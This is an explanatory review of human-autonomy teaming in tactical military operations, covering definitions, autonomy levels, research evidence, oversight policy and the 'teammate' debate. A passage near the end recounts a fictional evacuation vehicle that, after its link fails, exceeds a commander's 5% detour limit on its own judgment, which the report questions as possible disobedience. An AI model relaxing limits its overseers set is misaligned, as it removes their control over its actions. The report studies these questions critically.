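# Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Military Operations: The Concept and the Evidence

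## What human-autonomy teaming means in tactical operations

In human-autonomy teaming, people and partly self-directed machines pursue a shared goal and depend on one another's work to reach it. Armed forces want it for drones, ground robots, command posts and combat aircraft, partly to save manpower. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) note in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that such teams should in theory need fewer soldiers for the same mission.

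*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an example of human-autonomy teaming in which two people and a computer program operate a simulated reconnaissance drone. They have to photograph a series of ground targets in 40-minute missions. The program is the pilot. A human navigator plans the route and sets limits on speed and altitude. A human photographer works the camera, negotiates altitude and airspeed with the pilot, and tells the other two whether the picture was good. They communicate by typed chat. The US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the program in ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory, perception and action. The program has about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It reads its crewmates' messages, including misspelled ones, and writes its own.

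For convenience, this report calls the program in this crew the AI teammate, though researchers dispute whether any machine deserves that name. Operators are the people who work with the program, and also anyone who directs or supervises such a machine. The navigator pushes information by sending the next waypoint before the pilot asks for it, while a pilot who has to ask is pulling information.

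### The definition and its tests

The usual definition comes from a 2022 review by the organisational psychologist Thomas O'Neill and three co-authors, who thought researchers had been using the term loosely and confusing it with ordinary automation. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill defines a human-autonomy team as one or more people and one or more autonomous agents who are interdependent in activity and outcomes, each hold a distinct role that the others recognise, and work together towards a common goal. Under this definition, the machine must meet three tests: interdependence, a role of its own, and agency.

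Definitions of human-autonomy teaming differ on how much agency the machine must have. O'Neill's slides require a "degree of agency", while his co-author McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, requires a "significant degree". This difference matters because without the word "significant", almost any machine with a feedback loop would qualify. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, the data deposit for the same review, explain agency as a degree of self-government and self-directed behaviour, but they don't specify how much is enough.

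The program that pilots the drone meets the definition of a teammate. It and the rest of the crew depend on each other. The photographer cannot get a usable picture unless the program holds the right height and speed, and the program cannot set a course until the navigator supplies a waypoint. It has a distinct role because nobody else in the crew flies. It also determines for itself how to fly and what to type. Other military machines fit the definition less well.

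| Machine | Interdependence | Role of its own | Significant agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software drone pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Fixed autopilot | Mostly one-way | Doubtful | No | Fails |
| Remotely driven robot | Mostly one-way | Doubtful | No | Fails |
| Planning aid | Yes, in turns | Yes | Depends on the design | Borderline |
| Uncrewed wingman | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it chooses how to do its task | Passes on that condition |

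Pilots trust the autopilot with their lives, but Lyons and colleagues compare setting its heading and altitude to picking a floor in a lift. They contrast this with how a pilot would likely react to an autonomous drone replacing a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot would wonder whether the drone would help when needed and whether it understood the threat in the same way. These worries only make sense if the drone has choices to make. An uncrewed wingman that only holds formation doesn't raise them, so by these tests it is equivalent to an autopilot.

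Using a bomb-disposal robot does not count as human-autonomy teaming because a person steers its every movement. Any judgement the robot appears to show is the driver's.

It is hard to say whether a planning aid counts as a teammate. Suppose a staff officer asks software for three courses of action (proposed sequences of military actions that would carry out the commander's intent), reads them and picks one. The software has its own task, and the officer's decision depends on its output, but it does nothing before the request or after delivering the options. It would be much easier to call the software a teammate if it monitored the battle, detected the loss of a bridge and proposed a new plan without being asked. Many researchers count even the passive version as part of a team, so their totals may include such cases.

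The definition in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) requires the operator to perceive and accept the autonomous agent as a full member of the team. O'Neill's definition implies much the same, but he concedes that the studies in his review did not always make clear whether participants saw the agent that way. The review therefore included some studies without confirming that they met this part of its definition.

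### Automation, autonomy and the neighbouring terms

Automation does a narrow, well-defined task that its designers could program in advance. Lyons and colleagues describe autonomy as making decisions independently of human control, being able to respond to situations its designers did not foresee, and having some authority to direct its own actions. They weaken this distinction by adding that machines are deterministic, so the difference lies "in the eye of the human beholder", because people start to attribute goals and abilities to a machine when they can no longer see what determines its behaviour. On that view, a system could move from autonomy to automation as its operator came to understand it. It is more practical to treat autonomy as varying by degree and by task.

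The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Industry Day* (2022) slides define tactical autonomy as autonomous systems acting with "delegated and bounded authority of humans" in support of short-term actions that belong to a longer-term strategic vision. "Delegated" means that a person gave the machine the decision, and "bounded" means that the person also set limits, such as an area, a time or a type of target. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy at Howard University, which does this research for the US military, now uses a shorter definition that keeps the delegated and bounded authority but leaves out the short-term actions. The older version is more useful because the short time scale is most of what makes the autonomy tactical.

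Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, add that the teaming happens in real time. The machine decides and acts as the situation changes, while people can still monitor, intervene and override. They contrast this with strategic autonomy, the freedom of a nation or organisation to choose its own broad security goals.

Military organisations delegated decisions to people long before they could delegate them to machines. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) describes levels of autonomy that people in the armed forces already exercise, including tactical autonomy, in which commanders empower subordinates to make and execute decisions. Seen this way, a tactical machine joins an existing chain of delegation, and the commander faces the familiar problem of deciding how much to delegate and to whom.

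Human-machine teaming and human-AI teaming both overlap with human-autonomy teaming. Human-machine teaming is the broadest of the three terms, covering any machine, self-directed or not. The US Air Force uses it for a focus area of its tactical autonomy research. Human-AI teaming refers to the technology rather than to self-direction, so it easily includes an image classifier that only gives advice. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* classifies the terms by how close the interaction is and what kind of technology is involved, and reserves "teaming" for the closest and most interdependent collaboration. Usage is less consistent than this. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, observe that researchers on human-AI teaming commonly cite O'Neill's review for their definition, although it is about human-autonomy teaming.

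Crewed-uncrewed teaming, which older sources call manned-unmanned teaming, combines vehicles that have people aboard with vehicles that do not. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* includes an arrangement in which an operator sits beside the pilot of a crewed aircraft and is in charge of several drones. If the operator steers each drone by hand, the arrangement is crewed-uncrewed teaming but not human-autonomy teaming, because it fails the agency test. Conversely, the software pilot in the simulated crew belongs to a human-autonomy team even though nobody in that team is airborne.

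### Levels of autonomy

Researchers mostly use a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 to rank machines by how much of a decision they make before a person must act.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
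| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

O'Neill and his co-authors used the scale to define when a machine has agency. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), they treated levels 7 to 10 as high agent autonomy and level 6 as partial autonomy. Below level 6, the machine can only make suggestions or needs approval before it acts.

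*Teammates Instead of Tools* tested different levels of automation in a target identification experiment. Each participant monitored four software agents that detected objects, and each object had to be labelled on the mission map as friendly, neutral or enemy. At level 1, the participant chose the label. At level 4, the agents proposed one. At level 5, the agents marked a label for the participant to confirm or change. At level 7, the agents labelled the object themselves, and the participant could review and correct the label. The experimenters called level 7 "veto", although a veto before the act is level 6 on the original scale. Condition names in this literature do not always match the level numbers, so it is safer to compare what the machine could do.

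More seriously for this report, the scale measures a machine's permission to act but not its ability. A pressure-fused landmine would rate near the top because it detonates without human approval, but nobody would consider it a team member. A single number also hides differences between functions. Lyons and colleagues mention a well-known taxonomy that separates gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An uncrewed aircraft might fly itself at level 9 but have no role in choosing the target.

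Some specialists would drop such scales. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, doubt that the scales predict much about how people and highly automated systems perform, and question why design guidance still relies on them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep levels but define them by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. This suits tactical autonomy well, because a commander may restrict a very capable machine to a low level. The old scale is still useful for describing experiments, and most of the relevant studies use it or something close to it.

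### What researchers measure

O'Neill counted what the 76 studies in the 2022 review measured. Seventy measured the performance of the team or its members, 39 measured workload, 24 trust, 23 situation awareness and 15 coordination. Six looked at whether team members had shared mental models, meaning compatible understandings of the task and of each other.

Performance usually means a mission score. In the drone simulation, a crew loses points for missed targets and for time spent in warning or alarm states, and the rate of good photographs counts most. Workload is how hard the task feels, typically measured by a questionnaire after each mission. Situation awareness is understanding what is happening and what will happen next. Cooke and colleagues measure it for a whole team by disturbing the mission and observing whether the right members notice and correct the problem in time. They judge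 coordination by whether team members send the waypoint, negotiate altitude and report on the photograph in the right order and when the others need the information.

Trust, which operators usually report on a questionnaire, is different from reliance, which is whether they accept, check or override the machine's output. The two are not always correlated. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which a path planner proposed re-routing a drone. When participants saw the planner's reasons, their compliance doubled, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Showing reasons is one form of transparency, which covers what a machine displays about its actions, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. Unfortunately, O'Neill's list of the most common measures omits reliance, the behaviour that has consequences in combat.

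Designers want operators to have calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the machine is at the task. High trust is not a goal in itself, because an operator who trusts a poor target classifier is worse off than one who doubts it. To measure calibration, an experimenter needs to know both how much the operator trusts the machine and how often the machine is right, and a questionnaire measures only the operator's trust.

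### Why the comparison has to be three-way

Lyons and colleagues argue that human-autonomy teams may perform better than humans alone or machines alone, especially under high uncertainty. Testing this claim requires measuring performance on the same task for people alone (*H*), the machine alone (*M*) and the two together (*T*). If *T* exceeds *H*, the machine has helped the people. Teaming itself has improved performance only if *T* exceeds both *H* and *M*.

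In a hypothetical test, operators alone identify 70 of 100 radar contacts correctly, the machine alone identifies 85, and the two together identify 80. An experimenter who compared only the operators with the team would report a gain of ten contacts and recommend the team, without learning that it did worse than the machine alone because operators sometimes overruled the machine when it was right. An experimenter who compared only the machine with the team would see a loss of five and might dismiss the team, without learning how much teaming had improved the operators' results.

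The other two also don't determine *T*. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews one line of experiments in which an update that made an AI more accurate could make the human-AI team perform worse, because users had learned where the old version failed and the new one failed elsewhere. The paper also cites a review of health care, where AI often improves clinicians' performance but the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician and the AI, a result called "strong complementarity".

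The favourite example of successful teaming, which Lyons and colleagues mention, is of novice chess players who teamed with a program and outplayed masters. Their account compares the teams with strong human players but gives no result for the program alone.

Military tasks complicate the design because a commander may be unwilling to let a machine engage targets alone, so the machine-alone condition can describe a system that nobody would field. It is still worth running in simulation because it shows how much performance, if any, is lost by keeping a human check. A force may reasonably accept that loss for reasons of law or accountability. Crew experiments have a different problem. In the drone simulation, the natural comparison is between a crew with a software pilot and a crew of three people, which tests whether software can replace a human pilot. O'Neill's summary that mixed teams tend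 to lag behind all-human ones rests on comparisons of that kind. That finding is useful for judging substitution, but it doesn't show whether two people do better with a software pilot than without one.

### Where the subject has been studied

The 2022 review found 76 empirical articles that met its definition. O'Neill lists as a limitation that nearly all of the research took place in laboratories, where temporary student teams performed simulated tasks with little at stake. Most of what the studies measured can change over time, but researchers almost never tracked those changes.

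Later reviews, some of them larger, give a similar picture. Kargarnovin and colleagues collected 104 peer-reviewed studies of human-AI teaming published between 2015 and 2025. Aviation, military and defence operations together account for 12% of them, compared with 19% for gaming and entertainment. In the reviewers' list, only eight studies are labelled military and four more are labelled aviation only. Eight military studies in a decade is a thin evidence base. The reviewers also did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and their "performance" category includes perceived effectiveness as well as measured results.

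Hughes and Habli looked at 54 experiments and classed seven under aviation, military and space. Three of the seven are a moon-landing game, a spacecraft-maintenance simulation and an emergency aircraft-landing exercise. The other four are closer to tactical work: two studies of reconnaissance photography, one of search and destroy in the combat game *Arma III*, and one in which a person taught drones how to manoeuvre. This review and the one by Kargarnovin and colleagues both searched for "human-AI" teams or teaming, so they probably missed defence work published under "human-autonomy" or "manned-unmanned", and neither would pick up classified trials. The true number of military studies is higher than these counts, but it is hard to say by how much.

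The teams are also small. Of the 53 papers that Hughes and Habli analysed, 34 paired one person with one AI. In the largest group of studies, 18 in all, an AI makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. This is the planning-aid arrangement, which only marginally fits the definition. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer between such pairs and, for example, a three-member drone crew, though both are called teams. Chung, Holder and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*, which examined 25 testbeds (simulated tasks for experiments) used in 68 studies. A significant portion of that work also pairs one person with one agent, usually with the person in charge and with relationships that stay fixed throughout.

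Tactical units seldom look like that. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) sought a testbed for military-oriented research with at least four team members, flexible assignment of roles between people and agents, and high interdependence, which it considered most representative of military settings and probably the hardest kind of teamwork for an agent to support.

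## Concepts: who does what, and whether a machine can be a teammate

Most proposals for human-autonomy teams divide the work in roughly the same way. Hagos and colleagues leave the overall mission, its context and high-level decisions to operators. The AI teammate processes data in real time, offers recommendations and carries out assigned tasks such as reconnaissance and navigation. People still make serious ethical judgements, such as whether to accept a risk of civilian casualties.

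*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, proposes a similar split. The committee wants AI to do what it does best, such as fast computation, and what people would rather avoid because it is dull, dirty or dangerous. People would keep the key decisions and the adaptive planning. In the chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the committee argues that a person should stay in charge because people are legally and morally accountable for what they do, and because they perform better when they stay engaged. The second reason is awkward because much of the appeal of an AI teammate is that it lets the operator attend to something else.

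Knowing who is better at each task isn't enough to divide the work, because the tasks depend on one another. A drone may scan a hillside better than a soldier, and the soldier may be better at judging whether a parked truck matters. But the soldier can only judge what the drone reports, and the drone can only report the right things if someone has specified what matters. The committee also wants roles to overlap somewhat so that teammates can cover for each other, which takes back some of the manpower the team was supposed to save.

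Authority is separate from ability. The National Academies committee treats autonomy as freedom from someone else's control over a particular action. A soldier who may fire only on order has little autonomy over firing, however skilled. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a lot of autonomy over that one function.

### One reconnaissance task from start to finish

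Suppose a platoon must cross a bridge before dark, and its commander wants to know whether anyone is guarding it. An operator has a small drone that can fly, search and classify vehicles by itself.

The operator could steer the drone by hand, program every leg of the route, or state only the goal. The National Academies report describes an approach between these extremes called Playbook control, in which the operator picks a preset behaviour, or "play", and adjusts it. Here the operator chooses "search area", draws a box around the bridge, sets a 20-minute limit, and tells the drone to report any vehicle and stay inside the box. The drone chooses its own path. In experiments the committee reviewed, Playbook control reduced workload and was effective even in conditions the plays were not designed for. As of 2022, nobody had combined the approach with deep learning, so it is unclear how far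 these results apply to newer machines.

While the drone searches, the operator turns to the radio and the map. This is a sensible use of the time, but people who hand a task to automation tend to shift their attention elsewhere and stop following what the automation is doing. The committee calls this the multitasking effect.

Twelve minutes in, the drone detects a shape under some trees that might be an armoured vehicle. To get a better view, it would have to fly 50 metres outside the box, so it should request permission first. If jamming has cut the link, it can't, and what it does next depends on whether anyone decided beforehand that it should wait, return or carry on.

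The operator may also want to change how much the drone decides for itself. Researchers distinguish adaptable automation, where the person changes the level of autonomy, from adaptive automation, where the system does. A review that the committee cites found, from a limited number of studies, that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, task performance and user preference. But a busy operator may not have time to change the level. Adaptive automation makes most sense when there is no time to ask the operator. For example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter when it detects an imminent crash into terrain. The committee reports that the system has saved several lives but may also make pilots more complacent.

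Finally, the operator takes over the camera to examine the shape, but has not watched the last twelve minutes and does not know which side of the trees the drone has already searched, or why it rates the shape as a possible vehicle. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. People who supervise automation are slower to notice a problem and slower to understand it once they do. The National Academies committee lists several versions of this finding. In the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves results when it works and worsens them when it fails. In the "automation conundrum", the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be ready when needed.

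The usual division of roles therefore has a weak point, because it gives the hard cases to an operator who was doing something else during the easy ones. The committee points out that showing more information on the screen helps only after the operator has looked at it.

### What the main frameworks predict

Several frameworks aim to help operators handle exceptions and take over from the machine. The NASA researcher Jay Shively and colleagues proposed three tenets: the machine should show what it is doing and why, communication should run both ways, and the operator should direct who does what. If the tenets are right, an operator who can see and question the drone's reasons will take over faster and rely on the drone more when it is reliable and less when it is not.

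The National Academies committee describes the third tenet as letting the operator reassign functions as the work goes on. In *Human Automation Teaming*, an early version of the model, the automation instead "defers execution to the human". If that means the human must approve each action, the machine can reach only about level 5 on the ten-point scale, below the levels that O'Neill's review counts as high autonomy. The drone would also be unable to act whenever the link failed. The committee's version suits tactical work better because the operator can hand over the whole search and still set its limits.

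Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from interdependence, which they define as the relationships through which people and machines handle what they need from each other. They argue that designers should focus less on which tasks to give the machine and more on how each party's work affects the other's. A hard dependency is something the shared work requires, and a soft one is a chance to do the work better. In the bridge search, the drone has a hard dependency on the operator for the search area. Its dependency on the operator's local knowledge is soft, because it could finish without being told that farmers park tractors under those trees but would do better with that information.

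Supporting such relationships requires three properties. Observability means that each party can see enough of the other's state and progress. Predictability means that each can anticipate what the other will do. Directability means that each can influence the other's behaviour. A drone that streams clear video but does not respond to instructions is observable but not directable.

The framework predicts that making a machine more capable of working alone will not necessarily improve the team, and that fixing one dependency often creates another. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the second point with a guide dog, which helps a blind person navigate but must be told where to go. They applied their method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest with 26 teams and three tasks. This is a tougher test than most frameworks get, but the teams differed in programming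 skill and much else besides design method, so the results don't show how much the method contributed.

A more theoretical disagreement is about where a team's thinking takes place. One view is that it takes place in shared mental models, and that teammates perform well when their pictures of the equipment, the task, the teamwork and one another are similar and accurate. The National Academies report cites research on human teams that supports this. If this view is right, training or displays that bring the operator's and the drone's pictures of the situation closer together will improve the bridge search.

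Interactive team cognition, an approach associated with Nancy Cooke, who helped run the drone-crew experiments, treats team thinking as the way teammates interact, that is, who tells what to whom, and when. It predicts that a machine can have all the relevant information and still be a bad teammate if it passes that information on late. The approach is also practical for studying mixed teams, because researchers can log a drone's messages but can't give it a questionnaire about its mental model.

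The software pilot in Cooke's simulated crew could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what its crewmates needed to know, so they had to ask, and the crew processed targets more slowly. This result seems to fit the interactive view, though a proponent of shared mental models could argue that the pilot failed because it lacked a model of its teammates. The National Academies committee accepts both accounts of team cognition and says that high-level coordination would need a very deep model of the people on the team. For designers, the two views differ mostly in whether to put more effort into the machine's knowledge or into the timing of its messages.

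The committee also proposes dividing the time a machine needs to resolve an uncertainty by the time available, and keeping the ratio well below 1. If the drone needs six minutes to decide whether the shape is a vehicle and the platoon moves in eight, the ratio is 0.75, which is too high even if the drone explains its decision well afterwards.

All these frameworks are more useful for identifying what a team needs than for predicting how much it will gain. In 2022 the National Academies committee found no model that could quantify the relative importance of different team characteristics. It also doubted that human-AI teams would outperform people or machines alone unless the people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

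### Two proposals for tactical teams

Hagos and colleagues offer the framework aimed most directly at tactical operations. It has four parts:

- **Trust and transparency.** The machine explains itself through pictures, sound and touch, and adjusts the detail to the operator's expertise and mental state. Its autonomy rises or falls with its performance, the operator's behaviour and the stakes.
- **Function allocation.** Software moves tasks between people and machines according to workload, stress and mission needs.
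- **Situational awareness.** The system merges radar, satellite and ground-sensor data into one picture, and looks for differences between the operator's understanding and its own.
- **Ethical considerations.** The machine presents lawful options and their implications, and the system records what each team member contributed to a decision.

To develop the framework, Hagos and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2024 and grouped what they found into themes. They collected no new data and built no system, and they say that developing and validating the ideas is future work. Some parts of the framework have a solid basis. Engineers have long used Kalman filters to combine noisy sensor readings, and the claims about workload and awareness draw on decades of human-factors research. But the adaptive trust mechanism, the stress-based allocation of tasks, the comparison of human and machine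 understanding and the ethical adviser are proposals. The scenarios, such as the one in which AI spots threats that operators missed in urban combat, are only illustrations.

Some of the proposals also fit poorly with existing evidence. The framework has software reassign tasks in real time, but the limited research comparing this with reassignment by the operator favours the operator. The framework also raises the machine's autonomy after a run of accurate results, which reduces checking. That is reasonable if future cases resemble past ones, but an enemy will try to make sure they don't, and the lumberjack effect suggests that failures will be worse when the machine has more autonomy.

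The suggestion that AI should assess threats under high stress, while people keep decisions about civilian casualties, is harder to defend. An officer who has not followed the threat assessment is poorly placed to decide whether the threat justifies the risk to civilians.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, go a step further by writing down equations. In their proposal, people and AI learn from each other during a mission, and the AI's authority changes as they do. The model tracks six quantities: human expertise, AI competence, shared situation awareness (*S*), trust (*T*), the AI's authority (*U*) and the operator's mental workload. Authority changes at the rate

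*dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ*

where *σ* is uncertainty in the environment and the *k*s are weights. Trust and shared awareness push authority up, and uncertainty pulls it down.

They tried the model on one simulated case, in which a planning cell has an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences would cause disproportionate civilian harm. The starting values are *T* = 0.40, *S* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. Authority therefore initially rises at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. By this equation alone, uncertainty is a weak check on authority until trust drops. Even raising uncertainty to 1 would not make authority fall at the start, because the uncertainty term would reach only 0.25, against 0.2675 for the other two combined.

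In the simulation, trust and competence improve for half an hour and the AI's authority rises cautiously. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight loop can reduce the AI's autonomy, and the AI abruptly loses its authority. The estimated military advantage turns negative while expected civilian harm stays high. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective in this context, but it's hard to see how the simulation could show that, because no people took part and part of the fall in military advantage follows from the assumption that advantage depends on the AI's authority. The simulation is more useful as a warning that tying authority to trust can make a team lose its AI in the middle of a task.

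They also cite an experiment in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The proposal depends on better understanding leading to better team performance, but in the experiment it did not necessarily do so.

### What US policy requires when force is involved

The bridge search involves no force until someone wants to attack the vehicle under the trees. At that point a US unit would have to follow Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Both the 2012 version and the 2023 update require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

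The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. The National Academies report quotes the Congressional Research Service's reading that people must be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive also calls for adequate training and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

Two works from 2026 still draw on the 2023 directive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes from it the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) quotes the directive's requirements that personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and that they have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Wood notes that the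 directive does not explain how they should get that understanding.

Under the directive, a machine may find a target, recommend an attack and, in some designs, carry it out, but a person must have exercised judgement over the use of force at some point. How much judgement is "appropriate" depends on the situation. A commander who releases a weapon against ships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for ten minutes has made most of the important decisions in advance, while releasing it over a town for a day would leave many decisions to the machine. The directive therefore limits the machine's role more by restricting how much a commander can responsibly leave it to decide than by banning particular functions.

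Last-moment approval does not guarantee judgement either. If the operator at the bridge sees only a red box labelled "armoured vehicle" and has five seconds to respond, their approval adds little. A NATO working group cited in the National Academies report set a more demanding standard for "meaningful human control". It requires that the person be free to choose, be able to affect the system, have enough time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system and its environment will do.

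That phrase is becoming less common. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

### The dispute over "teammate"

Supporters of the word think autonomy creates problems that human teams already know how to solve. Lyons and colleagues argue that when people can't predict a machine's actions precisely, they need to know its intent, share an understanding of the task with it and communicate. Research on human teams has found that high-performing teams ask fewer questions yet still get the information they need, and that teams whose members volunteer information generally do better. A designer who thinks of the drone as a tool might never consider whether it should volunteer information.

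The best-known critic of the teammate idea is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose argument the National Academies report summarises. He thinks designers cannot deliver the perfect teammate or sidekick that the term suggests, and that users may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people remain in control. On this view, calling a target classifier a teammate encourages the operator to give it the benefit of the doubt, as they would a colleague. It also makes it easier to blame "the team" for a mistake afterwards, rather than the person who chose to use the classifier.

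The National Academies committee grants that these arguments have merit and that current AI falls well short of being a good teammate, but it keeps the word. It argues that an AI system can be a team member because it can have an interdependent role, unlike a rifle, a helmet or a map. A teammate also need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals. People, search dogs and drones worked together after the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, and the dogs did not need to search the way a person would. The committee adds that a teammate need not have equal authority, and it advises against giving AI human-like features.

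The committee's argument answers the claim that a machine teammate is a contradiction, but it only partly answers Shneiderman. It mostly shows that the word "teammate" is useful to researchers and designers, who can read the definition. Shneiderman is concerned about users, who will take the word in its everyday sense. The committee relies on definitions and research on teams, and doesn't compare how operators respond to the same machine when it is called a teammate and when it is called a tool.

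The over-promise rate, a measure the committee itself proposed, could help settle the matter. It is the share of relevant situations in which an AI system fails to meet expectations, so either a better machine or lower expectations will reduce it. If the critics are right, calling a machine a teammate should raise the rate even when the machine stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that the word "teammate" matters less than either side thinks. Wood repeats news reports from 2009 about bomb-disposal soldiers and their robots. One soldier, with tears in his eyes, brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. These are anecdotes, but they involve remotely driven robots with almost no autonomy. If soldiers become attached to machines that nobody would classify as teammates, dropping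 the word will not prevent that attachment.

### Humans as handlers

Wood instead proposes treating opaque AI systems somewhat like military dogs, with the people in charge of them as handlers. A dog is trainable and often very reliable, but its handler can't know what it is thinking and knows that it may misbehave. Handlers manage this by getting to know the dog, learning which situations confuse it and when not to let it off the leash.

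Wood draws on research that divides trust into judgments of whether someone is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. With machines, people mostly care about the first two. None of these strictly requires transparency, since people trust one another without being able to read each other's minds. Wood therefore puts less faith in AI-generated explanations than many researchers do, and more in time spent with the system.

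Handlers would start working with the AI while it is still being trained. They would learn what data it uses, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field they would decide whether conditions suit it, and would have to halt a strike if they thought the risk to civilians too great. Afterwards they would help with repairs and have a say in retraining. They would also bear responsibility for what the system does, which is how Wood hopes to close the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is to blame when an autonomous weapon causes harm.

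The animal analogy accounts for unpredictability better than the word "tool" does, and it makes rank clear, which "teammate" does not. The National Academies committee also thinks human-animal teams may be a better model than human ones. It lists as an open question whether methods from human-animal teams transfer to AI, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

Unlike a dog, an AI system can change overnight through a software update, and even an update that improves the system can undo what its handler has learned, as in the experiments that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed. Giving handlers a say in retraining would help, but it may be difficult when one model runs on thousands of machines. Wood acknowledges a related difference, that a fault in networked AI can spread across many platforms at once and an enemy can poison its training data.

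Familiarity may also make people overconfident. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners are not always as good at predicting their animals' behaviour as people with technical knowledge, though they can tell when something is wrong. This matters because the proposal relies on handlers' "gut feelings" when time is short. Nobody has tested whether handlers trained in this way predict an AI's failures better than ordinary operators do.

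Making the handler responsible establishes who answers for a mistake, but it may not be fair. A handler who ignored a known weakness deserves blame, whereas one who could not have discovered a flaw in the training data seems to be taking blame that belongs to the developer. Involving the handler early in training reduces this problem without removing it.

Attachment is the remaining difficulty, since the bond that makes dog teams work could lead soldiers to take risks for a replaceable machine. Wood suggests keeping the software separate from the vehicle, so that losing the vehicle does not mean losing the AI. The dog comparison can also mislead soldiers about why a machine behaves as it does. In an example from Hepworth and colleagues, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data. The soldiers may decide that it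 has bonded with the sergeant and treat it like the platoon's dog.

Wood wants handlers to view AI systems as collaborators, even though the systems are not agents, because he thinks it would be negligent to treat something unpredictable as if it were a hammer. This means he is not really on the critics' side of the dispute over wording. Critics could reply that people can be careful with a dangerous machine without thinking of it as a partner.

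### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that control assumes close supervision over a reliable link, but an enemy will jam the link and fast decisions will leave no time for supervision. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission and lets subordinates work out how to do it. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed directives written in advance, modelled on the ones patients write about their medical care.

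Mission command only partly fits machines, even by the proposal's own account. Hepworth and colleagues list six main principles and report an earlier assessment of whether each applies to machines. In that assessment, risk acceptance applies, but mutual trust does not, because a machine can't return it. The answer for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative is "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues suggest that a commander can have confidence in a machine instead of mutual trust. That seems right, but the confidence has to come from testing rather than loyalty or a shared culture.

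Their main illustration is a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander puts an unconscious soldier on a self-driving ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. The commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment, and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

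Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the kind they would expect from a good human subordinate. That is plausible for an evacuation, where waiting could kill the patient. But the order did not cover a failed link, and the vehicle responded by relaxing a limit that a person had set. The story is persuasive partly because it ends well. If the vehicle had driven into an ambush, the same decision would look like disobedience or a design fault.

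One reply to the worry about accountability is to place responsibility in the whole military unit and its chain of decisions, including design, testing and certification. This is more realistic than holding one operator responsible for everything. But it also comes close to the loss of accountability that critics of the term "teammate" fear, unless the unit records who approved each limit on the machine and who allowed the machine to exceed it.

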